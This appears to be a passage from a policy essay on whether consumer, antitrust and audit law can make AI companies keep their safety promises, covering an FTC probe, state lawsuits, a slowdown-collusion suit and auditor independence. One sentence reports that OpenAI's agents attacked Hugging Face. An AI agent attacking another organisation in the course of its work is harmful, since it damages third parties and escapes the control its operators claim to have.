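The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is the most important current test of whether a general consumer law applies to companies' safety promises. The agency confirmed it on 30 September 2026, a day after both companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Constantin (2026) reports in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* that the agency is examining whether the companies broke the law it uses to protect consumers and competition. The FTC also plans to seek information from METR, the non-profit that tests AI models.

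On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The marketing material is especially relevant to reputation, because in a deception case the agency compares what a company told customers with what it did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

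The FTC has not publicly identified a false statement by either company, and it is unclear whether it will sue. To sue, it would also have to connect the incidents to consumers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another business, so the FTC might argue that OpenAI had misled ChatGPT's users about how well it controlled its models. It could also call the conduct unfair without showing a broken promise, but it would have to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

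Anthropic has told investors that the FTC inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. It also warned them to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and it has been in court against the same administration since the Pentagon dispute. Customers who think the inquiry is political will learn little from it unless the FTC publishes evidence.

The states may get an answer sooner. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and ignored safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. Florida contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety with the harm it blames on ChatGPT, according to PPC Land. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October also accuse it of misleading users, including children, about safety.

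### Will companies promise less?

If breaking a promise is illegal, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The later White House accord sets no conditions under which a company would delay a model.

The timing doesn't show that legal risk caused either choice. Anthropic gave other reasons for its change. Google and OpenAI had loosened their commitments months before SB 53 became law, so companies evidently weaken their promises even without the threat of a fine.

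OpenAI's behaviour since then is some evidence against the worry. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought the request might hold back competitors and help OpenAI show regulators that it cared about safety after the Hugging Face attack, but neither motive would make the stricter rules less binding.

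Customers could still be better informed if companies made fewer promises. If careless companies avoid promises that a court can enforce, the companies that make them will stand out. But penalties must be large enough to deter careless companies from making those promises, and $1 million is too small. Lawmakers can also limit how far companies cut back their promises by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 partly does this, but it lets companies decide how much risk is too much.

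### When companies promise to slow down together

A company that fears losing a race may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to slow down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

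The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because rivals can legally say similar things in public, or even behave alike, without one. The subscribers will also have to show that they lost out, for example by paying more or getting a worse product. If they succeed, American law entitles them to three times their losses.

An actual agreement between companies might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, which they had defended by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. Joint work on safety tests would probably be easier to defend than a joint decision to delay products, because it needn't reduce what customers can buy.

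Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. He is wary of letting developers make safety agreements with each other, even as his agency investigates whether two developers were careless. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance could protect joint testing without allowing companies to divide up the market.

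### Can audits make care visible?

An independent audit could make outsiders more likely to discover a skipped safety measure. In the earlier example of a company with a premium of 100 a year, a one-in-five chance of discovery made the expected loss 54. If audits raised that chance to four in five, the expected loss would be 216, and the company would pay for the measure that costs 80. But if a race cut the weight the company puts on next year's profit to 0.6, the expected loss would be 36, and the company would skip even the measure that costs 40.

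The August 2025 draft of SB 53 included independent audits (Stanford Law School, 2025), but the final law doesn't require them. Developers must describe any role outside evaluators played in their risk assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a company can comply without using an outside evaluator.

By September 2026, several AI leaders wanted more outside checking. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI supported a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would place outside evaluators inside the leading developers. Amodei wanted evaluators to have almost the same access as employees, and Elon Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models.

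Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. They also need agreed ways to measure risk, a way to tell the right outsiders when a company fails a check, and rules that force the company to fix the problem. The White House accord doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so customers may learn no more than they do now. A confidential audit could still help regulators or a court establish later what managers knew.

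The accuracy of an audit also depends on who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported falsely that emissions were within the limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to make such false reports, and the factories reduced their pollution. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories normally did.
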